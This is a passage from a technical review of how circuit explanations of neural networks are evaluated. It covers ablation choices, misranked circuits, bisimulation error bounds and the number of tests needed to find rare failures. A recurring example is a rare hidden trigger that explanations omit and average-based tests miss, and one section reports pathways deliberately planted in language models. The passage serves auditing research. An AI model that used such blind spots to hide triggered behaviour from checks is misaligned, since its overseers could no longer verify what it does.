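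The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the network's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. But calculated individually, the prompts give 200% and 75%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. On single prompts, their circuit's percentages varied very widely, with some above 10,000%, so it matched the network on average but seldom on a given prompt.

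Another circuit, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues replaced the parts outside the circuit with resampled values instead of mean values. The resampled values always came from a player of a different sport, so they carried a wrong answer, which makes this a clear case of spoofing. The result does not refute the original study, whose purpose was only to locate where the model recalls the fact.

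Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny network compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of the network's connections carries only each character's position, which is the same in every input. Replacing its value with zeros removes this information, but resampling the value from another input preserves it, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier study had tested three search programs using resampling but scored the results against the correct circuit for zeros, and the programs seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for searching and scoring, and had all three programs work with single connections, each found the correct circuit exactly.

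Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly determines the task. A reader of their post replied that a question asked clearly enough has a correct ablation, and they agreed. That seems right, but few papers state the question.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the same circuits in three ways, and the scores still varied. The Docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are programs that search for circuits automatically.

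| Task and circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC, 52 connections | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring, ACDC, 129 connections | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG, 500 connections | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

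Of the Docstring circuits, the one found by hand scores highest with mean ablation and lowest with resampling. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits found by patching in values from corrupted prompts scored 0.00 in two models under mean ablation, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Conclusions about networks can also depend on the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a small advantage for circuits tested on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling and in none with mean ablation, and it vanished when zeros were used.

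### When the worse circuit gets the better score

If only the level of the scores changed, researchers could still use them to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They were concerned about context distortion, their term for how overwriting the rest of the network changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A circuit may then score well because it works well with the replacement values rather than because it reproduces the network's behaviour.

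They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger one would naturally preserve more. The comparison uses two measurements:

- The faithfulness score comes from 100 validation prompts. It is the negative KL divergence between the intact network's output probabilities and the circuit's.
- Held-out behaviour comes from 100 other prompts. It is the share on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network, mistakes included. The left-out parts take their values from three other prompts in turn.

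A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better held-out behaviour has the lower faithfulness score. Ties don't count as misrankings, but they stay in the total.

Geng and colleagues first made their own circuits by swapping some connections or heads of a known circuit for others outside it. In one of their tasks, Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about something that began in a given year with a later year. On this task, the faithfulness score misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when it used resampling and 53.4% when it used zeros. With zeros, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. But zeros did better than mean ablation when the published IOI circuit was compared with its edited versions, misranking 3.9% of pairs while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

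They then ran four search programs 30 times each on four language-model tasks and compared circuits from the same program. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, EAP-IG is a refinement of it, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which to keep. The table shows the share of pairs misranked:

| Program | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
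| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Scores based on logits or on differences in probability gave similar rates with resampling.

To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour differed by at least half a percentage point and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact network's signals on some of the left-out connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. For 96 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, a selection from 5% of the groups was enough, typically with about 17 connections.

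### What "worse" means in this test

The standard of held-out behaviour is itself an ablation score, because running a circuit requires replacing the parts it leaves out with something. Geng and colleagues always use resampling for this. The 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zeros and resampling often give different results, in a design that treats resampling as correct. Moreover, the standard on that task is whether the circuit names a later year, so it measures ability at the task rather than agreement with the network.

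This objection doesn't apply to some of their results. Ten of the tasks use small artificial networks whose mechanism is known. For nine of these, the researchers made 30 versions of the true circuit with three-quarters of its connections exchanged. When zeros replaced the omitted parts, none of the versions outscored the true circuit in six of the networks, but 19, 30 and 30 of them did in the other three. When the mean or resampling was used instead, no version outscored the true circuit in any of the nine. This is good evidence against using zeros, at least for choosing between circuits.

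The type of ablation can't explain the reversal rates of 13.2% to 24.4% among discovered circuits, because the score and the standard both use resampling. But one measures how often a circuit agrees with the network's answer, and the other measures the average divergence between their output probabilities. Suppose the network gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.6 on each of two prompts, with only one alternative. Circuit A gives that answer 0.51 both times, and circuit B gives it 0.6 and 0.49. A agrees with the network on both prompts and B on only one, yet B has the lower average divergence, 0.012 against 0.016. Geng and colleagues would count this pair as misranked, although neither measure is wrong. They acknowledge that the two rankings need not match, and ask whether the difference matters much in practice.

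With resampling, the loss from misranking a pair is usually small. Most tasks have 100 prompts with three replacements each, so scores change in steps of a third of a percentage point. The median loss among the 959 misranked pairs was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300, and only 36 pairs lost 5 points or more. Another 100 prompts might well reverse many of these misrankings. With zeros, 506 of 2,192 misranked pairs lost at least 5 points, which is harder to dismiss.

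The restoration experiment has a similar weakness. When two scores are close, many changes to the network could reverse their order, so one of up to 50 attempts could easily do so by chance. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. They also note that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. The experiment shows that rankings can depend on a few connections outside the circuit, but it gives less reason to think that the ranking after restoration is the true one.

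A small lead in faithfulness is thus a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another of the same size, especially when the lead was measured with zeros in place of the omitted parts. It is still unclear whether good search programs are regularly steered to the wrong mechanism because, as Geng and colleagues say, matching the network's outputs doesn't establish that a circuit is the real mechanism.

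### Pathways that only an intervention switches on

Replacement values can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but become active under an intervention and influence the output. The intervention may then produce the expected answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

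In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions relied on them. On a pronoun task, the distance between the altered state and the nearest natural one was worse than chance at identifying those interventions. A better test held later neurons within their natural ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. It worked well when a pathway drove individual neurons outside those ranges, but often failed when only the combination of values was unusual.

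Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained intervention on subject–verb agreement. Hidden pathways therefore do not generally explain high scores in the older models used in most circuit research. But Liu and Chen changed the state at one place at a time, while a circuit test overwrites most of the network at once, so their low rates may not apply to circuit tests.

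### Mistakes that a circuit does not reproduce

The parts outside a circuit may handle rare cases, which have little effect on an average score. GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of IOI prompts wrong. The hand-made circuit for this task has a faithfulness score of 0.956, but Zhang and colleagues found that, with mean ablation, it agrees with the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network gets right and only 15.2% of those the network gets wrong. On the rest of the network's errors, the circuit gives the correct name, so it performs the task better than the network does.

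One possible reason is that the network is nearly undecided when it errs, so any disturbance changes its answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers given by equally narrow margins, and the gap persisted for every IOI circuit. They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a text position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 points. With random additions of the same kind, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3%.

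Some of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence, which should not affect the choice of name and was assumed to be irrelevant in the hand-made circuit. When the researchers gave the added heads information from a version of the prompt with the object changed to "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of 137 cases.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for the inputs that the network gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose the right answer in the trigger example is *c*, and zero replaces the trigger. The explanation then agrees with 100% of the network's correct answers and 0% of its errors. Both figures stay the same however rare the trigger is, but measuring the second requires a test set with at least one error.

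## Bisimulation metrics and error at each step

Circuit scores compare a circuit with the whole network at the final output. Computer scientists who verify hardware and software often compare two systems one step at a time instead, then calculate how far apart the systems can drift later. Their central concept is bisimulation, a relation between states that requires related states to look alike and to have the same probability of moving to each group of related states.

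### States that behave alike

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state has a label, which is all an observer can see. For example, a machine might alternate between a day mode and a night mode until it breaks:

| State | Label | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Working | Night (0.9) or Broken (0.1) |
| Night | Working | Day (0.9) or Broken (0.1) |
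| Broken | Broken | Broken (1) |

Day and Night are bisimilar because they have the same label and each leads to a working state with probability 0.9 and to Broken with probability 0.1. Merging them gives a two-state chain that produces the same labels with the same probabilities. Verification programs merge states this way because realistic systems often have too many states to check directly.

Now suppose that the machine breaks with probability 0.11 at night. Day and Night are no longer bisimilar, and they wouldn't be even if the probabilities differed by only a billionth. Exact bisimulation is therefore of little use when the probabilities are estimates or come from training. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to relax the definition because of this sensitivity to small changes.

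### A tolerance and a distance

The best-known relaxation is ε-bisimulation. It requires that, for any related states *s* and *t* and any set *A* of states,

- *s* and *t* have the same label,
- the probability of moving from *s* into *A* is at most ε greater than the probability of moving from *t* to a state related to one in *A*.

The same must hold with *s* and *t* exchanged. For the altered machine, ε = 0.01 is enough to relate Day and Night.

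These tolerances add up. Spork and colleagues describe a row of states in which each is slightly more likely than the one before to move to a certain goal. With 101 states and a probability that rises by 0.01 from each state to the next, all neighbours are 0.01-bisimilar, but the first state never moves to the goal and the last always does. Merging neighbours one after another can therefore group states that behave completely differently.

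A bisimulation metric instead gives every pair of states a distance. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use a version for labels that amounts to

*d*(*s*, *t*) = 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise γ × *W*(next states of *s*, next states of *t*)

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later differences less weight. *W* is the transport distance between two distributions. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states, and *W* is the smallest total that results when each amount moved from state *x* to state *y* is multiplied by *d*(*x*, *y*). The distance *d* appears on both sides of the equation because how much two states differ depends on how much their successors differ. Only one set of distances, called the fixed point, satisfies the equation.

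For the altered machine, let *x* be the distance between Day and Night. Both are at distance 1 from Broken, which has a different label. Day leads to Night with probability 0.9 and to Broken with probability 0.1, while Night leads to Day with probability 0.89 and to Broken with probability 0.11. The cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other moves 0.89 from Night to Day at cost *x*, moves 0.01 from Night to Broken at cost 1, and leaves the rest on Broken. With γ = 0.9,

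*x* = 0.9 × (0.89*x* + 0.01), so *x* = 0.009 / 0.199 ≈ 0.045.

A computer can find this value by starting from 0 and applying the equation repeatedly, which gives 0.009, 0.016, 0.022 and so on, approaching 0.045. The result is larger than the one-step difference of 0.01 because the risk recurs every day. The distance is 0 exactly when two states are bisimilar.

### What a small error guarantees later

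The distance limits how much discounted probabilities can differ. Suppose a breakdown after *n* steps counts as 0.9ⁿ. The expected value is then about 0.485 starting from Day and 0.487 starting from Night. These differ by roughly 0.003, well below the limit of 0.045, partly because the machine soon switches to its other mode.

If two states are ε-bisimilar, the probabilities of any event that depends only on the first *k* steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, without discounting. This holds because one can pair the random moves of the two systems so that the systems stay in related states with probability at least 1 − ε at each step.

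| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.63 | More than 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |

Spork and colleagues give a chain that reaches this limit exactly, so a tighter limit would need more assumptions about the system. The guarantee disappears when time is unlimited. For any ε > 0, a state that never changes is ε-bisimilar to one that moves to a goal with probability ε at every step, yet the first never reaches the goal and the second is certain to reach it eventually.

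This problem goes away if states that can never reach the goal have their own label. The probabilities of ever reaching the goal then differ by at most ε times the expected number of steps until the system reaches the goal or can no longer reach it. With ε = 0.001 and 50 expected steps, the limit is 0.05. But if the goal is a dangerous output, someone has to know in advance which states can never lead to it, and people often want an explanation in order to learn this.

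The distance can also jump. Without discounting, the distance between these two states satisfies *x* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε, so it is 1 for every positive ε but 0 when ε is 0. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, warn that such jumps make the distance unreliable when the probabilities come from experimental data. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, establish exactly when jumps can occur and find that checking for them takes little more computation than computing the distance.

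Discounting removes the jump in this example. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the distance is about 0.009. But it does so by giving almost no weight to late events. After 100 steps, the weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than 0.00003. A heavily discounted distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will fail after behaving well for a long time.

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, calculate how much error merging states can add at each step. Whether that error then grows depends on the system. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves an error bound for certain control systems that is the same for any number of steps, which is possible when a system damps small differences.

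The kind of guarantee can also depend on what it is used for. In *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) distinguish guarantees that two systems produce similar outputs from guarantees about a particular requirement, such as never entering an unsafe region. The second kind may be tighter, and some are one-sided, so the simple model may overestimate a risk but never underestimate it. This would be enough for many safety decisions.

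### Local and end-to-end error

Locally consistent abstractions apply single-step checking to explanations of networks. They test the consistency condition separately for each variable of the explanation, and the local error is the difference between the two routes. Each check starts from the network's own values, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next. Adding up the local errors gives a score for the whole explanation.

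Such a check needs an explicit abstraction map for every intermediate variable, which researchers would usually have to learn from data. Interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing avoid this by comparing only final outputs, but they let an early error propagate through the rest of the computation.

If every local check succeeds exactly for all possible states, the final outputs must agree. Small local errors, however, don't guarantee that the final outputs will be close. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), whose motion is chaotic, so tiny differences in its position grow exponentially. The network calculates with 64-bit numbers, accurate to about 16 digits, while the explanation does the same calculation with 32-bit numbers, accurate to about 7.

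At each step, rounding to 32 bits introduces a relative error of at most about 6 in 100 million. If differences double every half second, an error of that size grows as large as the motion itself after 24 doublings, or 12 seconds. After that, the explanation predicts the pendulum's position no better than a guess, even though its local error is almost zero.

The local score is the better guide to what the network computes, because the explanation has the right equations and applies them in the right order, but the end-to-end score is the one to use for predicting a particular output. An explanation can also be wrong at every step and still give the right output. This can happen if the network outputs only whether a value is positive and the explanation gets the size of the value wrong but not its sign. A large gap between the two scores shows that later steps amplify or erase the explanation's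 errors.

### A trigger as part of the state or as noise

In the network with the rare trigger, the last step outputs *c* OR *t*, and the explanation leaves out the trigger *t*. The explanation's one-step error depends on how we define the network's state before that step.

Suppose the state includes both *c* and the trigger *t*. Dropping *t* merges the state where *c* = 0 and *t* = 0 with the one where *c* = 0 and *t* = 1. The first always leads to output 0 and the second always leads to output 1, so relating them requires ε = 1.

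Alternatively, one can treat *t* as if the network drew it at random during the last step. The state is then just *c*. When *c* is 0, the network outputs 1 with probability 0.001 and the explanation never does. When *c* is 1, both always output 1. Now ε = 0.001 is enough.

| Treatment of *t* | Smallest ε | Distance with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the state | 1 | 0.9 |
| Fresh noise | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

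Using noise is very tempting because most networks are deterministic once their inputs are fixed. If an explanation of such a network merges any two states that lead to different outputs, the strict treatment gives ε = 1, the worst possible score. Almost every useful explanation would get this score.

Noise is a reasonable description of details that vary independently from one step to the next, but a trigger may not vary that way. Suppose the network is run 1,000 times in a row, with *c* always 0. If *t* is fresh noise, about 63% of such series contain at least one wrong output, and few contain more than three. If the trigger instead stays on or off for a whole series, as a phrase in a long document would, then 999 series in 1,000 contain no errors, and every output in the remaining one is wrong. The average in both cases is one wrong output per series.

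An attacker who knows the trigger can also turn it on deliberately, and then the probability of 0.001 no longer applies. Whether the trigger affects the error at all therefore depends on which details of the network are treated as random. Anyone who reports a small ε should state which details they treated this way and why those details are independent from step to step.

### Merging neurons and compressing networks

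Bisimulation can also apply to the neurons of a network, with each layer as one step. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) groups the neurons within each layer. Neurons may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant added to their input) and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. In one example, two neurons that always take the same value feed into two neurons in the next layer, one with weights of 1 and 3 and the other with weights of 2 and 2. Both receive four times the shared value, so one neuron can replace them without changing the network's output.

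Few neurons in a trained network match exactly, so Prabhakar also defines δ-bisimulation, which allows the biases and total weights to differ by up to δ. For example, δ = 0.2 is enough to merge two neurons with incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 from a single input. If the input is 10, the original values are 8 and 10. The merged neuron keeps one of the two weights, so its value is off by 2 for the other neuron. A neuron can be close enough to two others that are not close enough to each other, so there may be several equally good ways to merge.

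Prabhakar proves a limit on how far the smaller network's output can be from the original's. If *e* is the limit on the error after each layer, starting from 0 at the input, then

*e* after layer *i* = 2*a* × (*e* after layer *i* − 1) + *b*

For common activation functions, *a* is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. The term *b* is the new error that merging adds at each layer, and is proportional to δ. After *k* layers the limit is *b* × ((2*a*)ᵏ − 1) / (2*a* − 1). (Prabhakar prints 2/*a* instead of 2*a* in the power, which appears to be a slip, because the recursive formula gives 2*a*.)

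With 50 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, 2*a* is 50. After six layers, the limit is about 320 million times *b*. The actual error would almost certainly be far smaller, since the formula assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one and that all errors add up without cancelling. But a limit this large gives no practical assurance, even for a small network. Prabhakar reports no experiments.

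*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) avoids the layer-by-layer growth by measuring the end-to-end error directly. Its approximate bisimulation error is the largest difference between the outputs of a network and its compressed version over a chosen set of inputs. Xiang and Shao calculate it by placing the two networks side by side, adding a layer that subtracts one output from the other, and using existing software to find every value the difference could take. Despite its name, the measure doesn't compare intermediate states, so the compressed network may work in a completely different way.

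Xiang and Shao tested approximate bisimulation on 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. The original networks have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the compressed versions have two layers of 10. To check a safety property, they enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by the approximate bisimulation error. If the compressed network never reaches the enlarged set, the original never reaches the actual unsafe set.

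This proved 18 of the original networks safe. In one case the check took 0.2 seconds instead of 94. The other nine remained uncertain, and checking the originals directly showed that six were safe and three were not. The 18 networks all had errors of 0.0254 or less, while the six safe networks that the method could not prove safe had errors of 0.0369 or more. The tolerable error for this property and these networks was apparently around 0.03.

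*SimCert* (2026) also tracks error through the layers, but it uses the actual weights of both networks. For a given region of inputs, it bounds the values in the original and compressed networks together with the accumulated difference between them, and so limits how much their outputs can differ.

### Simplified models of trained policies

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. Delgrange and colleagues simplify both the policy and the environment it acts in. They record the states a trained policy visits, such as the positions and speeds of a cart that balances a pole. A neural network then learns to compress these continuous states into 9 to 16 bits and predict how the compressed states change. This produces a simpler policy and a finite model that verification software can check.

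Let *L* be the average one-step error of the model's predictions in states that the simplified policy visits. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average bisimulation distance between a real state and its compressed version is at most γ*L* / (1 − γ). This bound is useful because *L* can be estimated from recorded behaviour, whereas computing the distance is impractical.

In five small control tasks, the measured *L* was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. With γ = 0.9, even an *L* of 0.2 gives a limit of 1.8, which excludes nothing because the largest possible distance is 1. The limit is below 1 only if *L* is less than about 0.11, or about 0.01 with γ = 0.99. Delgrange and colleagues note that their estimate of *L* tends to be higher than its true value. The simplified policies earned about as much reward as the originals, which is better evidence of their quality than the limit.

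Averaging also gives a weak guarantee for rare states. When two real states share a compressed version, the limit on their distance is multiplied by a factor equal to the sum of 1 divided by each state's probability. If the policy visits one of them once in 1,000 steps, the factor is at least 1,000. The trigger example shows why this factor is necessary. The average one-step error is 0.00075, but all of it comes from the state with the trigger on and *c* equal to 0, which has a probability of 0.00075. Dividing the error by the probability gives 1, the same value as ε when the trigger is part of the state.

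### The distance from language models

None of the network results so far involves an explanation of a language model. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons each, and the control tasks involve objects such as a pendulum or a simulated lunar lander. Research from 2026 has applied bisimulation to language models, but mostly to their behaviour.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) make the most direct use of bisimulation metrics in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. They start an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, twice from the same conversation and compare its actions at each turn. Equivalent actions score 0, contradictory ones 1 and unclear cases 0.5. The discounted sum of these scores is a bisimulation-style distance between the two runs. In the final evaluation, a second language model judged whether actions were equivalent.

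Abichandani and colleagues then trained agents to reduce this distance. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the distance fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on one set of tasks but stayed at about 0.87 on another set involving airline customer service. They attribute the high value to small early differences that cascade over later turns, much as in the pendulum. The measure treats the model as a black box, and an agent that always fails in the same way gets a perfect score.

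Other researchers build small models that people can read. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns records of agents' actions into a diagram of states and transitions, but notes that the diagram describes the observed records, not the process that generated them. *PrefixGuard* (2026) merges partial records if they carry a similar risk of failure and the same next event leads to similar risks from both. Otherwise, it warns, a merged state would "erase differences that matter for diagnosis". This test is close to the condition that separates the states with the trigger on and off, but the method can apply it only if the records include enough runs with the trigger on.

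Three papers look inside the model. *BiPACE* (2026) uses an agent's hidden representations as a stand-in for bisimulation distance to group situations during training. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) bounds the error in one attention step when some of a language model's internal values are stored less precisely. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) compares the mechanisms of two networks over an entire space of inputs instead of a sample, and applies this to a two-layer language model with simplified attention. These papers compare a model with itself, a compressed copy or another network, and none tests a human-readable explanation.

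To close the gap, researchers would need a map from a language model's internal states to those of an explanation, a limit on the error of each step, and a limit on how much later steps can amplify that error. The limit on amplification looks hardest to get, because worst-case limits like Prabhakar's become useless within a few layers, and measuring the amplification on sample inputs gives no guarantee for other inputs.

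## Averages, worst cases and the number of tests

Tests on a sample of inputs cannot rule out failures on other inputs, but they can put an upper bound on how often an explanation fails. If the test inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and the explanation passes every test, that bound depends only on the number of tests.

### How many tests it takes to find a rare error

Suppose an explanation and a network disagree on a share *p* of tests. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss the error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, this must be at most 0.05, so

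*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation holds for small *p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. In the trigger example, the network and the explanation disagree on 0.075% of ordinary inputs, so finding the error takes about 4,000 tests. After 1,000 tests, there is still a 47% chance of having found no disagreement.

The same arithmetic works in reverse. If *n* tests produce no failure, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*:

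| Tests without a failure | Limit on the error rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 750 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The limit applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. If the tests set the trigger by a coin flip, the error rate is 37.5%, and seven tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding the error. Choosing better interventions can therefore help far more than running more tests, but here that requires testing the unmapped part.

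The formula does not include the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues checked this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a known program into the weights of a transformer. Their program ranks each number in a list by counting how many of the others are smaller. They compiled it for nine list lengths from 2 to 15 and compared the correct explanation with one that has a single mistake. The wrong explanation gives the first number the highest rank instead of the lowest whenever that number is the smallest.

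In a random list of *ℓ* different numbers, this happens with probability 1/*ℓ*. Méloux and colleagues calculated that detecting it with 95% probability should take about 2.5*ℓ* tests, slightly less than 3/*p* because the error is fairly common. They ran the comparison 100 times at each length, and all four versions of their measure needed close to the predicted number. They concluded that the number of tests depends mainly on how rare the error is, not on the transformer's internal complexity.

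Longer lists made both the network larger and the error rarer, so the growth alone could not separate the two causes. The evidence for rarity is the close match with a prediction based only on it. Enlarging the network while keeping the error rate fixed would be a cleaner experiment, but the conclusion is hardly in doubt, since it follows from the arithmetic for any independent tests. Size still matters in practice because each test takes more computation on a larger network, which probably also has more rare behaviours to find. Méloux and colleagues report that 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the wrong explanations in their benchmark, but this is reassuring only about errors that appear in roughly a tenth of tests or more.

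### Scores that survive repeated checking

Most explanations fail some tests, so researchers usually want to know how high an explanation scores. They rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They may look at the results after 100 tests, run more if the results are unclear, and stop once the score looks good. Each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result, so a standard 95% confidence interval will miss the true score more than 5% of the time.

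Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this problem. Like the general error formula with an average as its summary, the method writes the score as an expectation:

score = average of *Y*(*x*, *i*) over inputs *x* from *D* and interventions *i* from *Π*

Here *Y* is the result of one test, such as whether the two outputs match, scored between 0 and 1. The researcher has to state both distributions.

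If the number of tests, *n*, is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ± √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*)), where *δ* is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 tests and *δ* = 0.05, this is ±0.043. To let researchers stop at any point, Asiaee divides the 5% among all possible stopping points, giving 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²) to the *n*th. These shares add up to 5%, so with 95% probability every interval contains the true score. The interval after 1,000 tests widens to ±0.095.

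A second construction gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. It works like a gambler betting against the claim that an explanation fails 10% of tests. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold, so the claim can be rejected if it does. The method limits bets so that each success multiplies the money by at most 1.05, and at that rate 62 successes in a row are enough. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying a score of at least 0.90 for an exact copy of a network took 64 tests, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding version. An auditor who committed to a number of tests in advance and saw no failures would need only 29, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests needed.

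The main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256, 128 or 64 in several ways, and then tested the simplified networks with interchange interventions. Each test took two images and swapped each remaining unit between them with a certain probability. The table gives some of the results:

| Simplification | Score, swap probability 0.5 | Score, swap probability 0.1 | Tests to certify 0.90 at 0.1, betting | The same, Hoeffding |
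|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 256 units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merge units, leaving 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keep 256 random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |
| Merge units, leaving 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 | 131 | 3,393 |
| Keep the 128 units that vary most | 0.493 | 0.917 | 4,725 | Not within 10,000 |

None of the simplified networks could be certified at 0.90 when the swap probability was 0.5, but several could when it was 0.1. At 0.1, betting intervals also needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. Because the same networks can pass or fail depending on the swap probability, a certificate means little unless that probability is reported with it. Even a random half of the units was certified at 0.1, which suggests that passing this milder test takes little understanding of the network.

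Certification was also practical on a language model. Asiaee restored parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small while the rest of the model processed a corrupted prompt. The full set of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the original behaviour on average, and certifying at least 95% took 357 tests. Three heads alone recovered 96.4%. These scores cap recovery at 100%, which stops extreme values from dominating the average but also gives a perfect score to a circuit that overshoots the network.

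Researchers who pick the best of many circuits need stricter intervals, because the chosen circuit may have scored best by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted probability of error by the number of candidates. With betting intervals, this adds relatively few tests. In the gambling example, a candidate that never fails needs 62 tests on its own and 156 if it is one of 100 candidates.

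### Looking for failures without distorting the score

Someone who has found a failure will want to test similar cases, but a plain average over those tests would make the explanation look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this with importance weights. A share 1 − *α* of the tests is drawn from the stated distribution *Π*, and the remaining share *α* is aimed at cases where failures seem likely. Each result is weighted by the probability of its intervention under *Π* divided by its probability under this mixture. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*), so a few results can't dominate the estimate.

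In the trigger example, suppose *Π* switches the trigger on in one test in 1,000, but an auditor suspects the trigger and deliberately switches it on in 30% of tests. The auditor needs 12 tests, instead of about 4,000, for a 95% chance of finding a failure. Each result with the trigger on has a weight of only 0.0033, so the expected error is still 0.00075.

The gain depends entirely on how good the suspicion is. In Asiaee's own comparisons, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed more tests than plain sampling. It took a median of 118 tests, against 88, to show that a poor simplification scored below 0.70, and 3,800, against 1,217, to certify a good one at 0.90. The poor simplification failed so often that there was no need to search for failures, and the experiments did not include a rare failure.

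Asiaee states that certifying a score does not establish that the score measures the right thing. The score is also an average. The explanation that omits the trigger has a true score of 0.99925, so it has a 64% chance of passing 600 tests without a failure. That is about enough tests to certify, correctly, that its score is at least 0.99.

### Searching published circuits for their worst inputs

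A user who worries about rare failures can look at the largest errors in a sample as well as the average. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for the published circuits for the IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring tasks. They drew a million pairs of prompts for each circuit and used the second prompt in each pair for resampling. The table shows the KL divergence between the outputs of the network and the circuit when both prompts in a pair shared details such as the object and the place:

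| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

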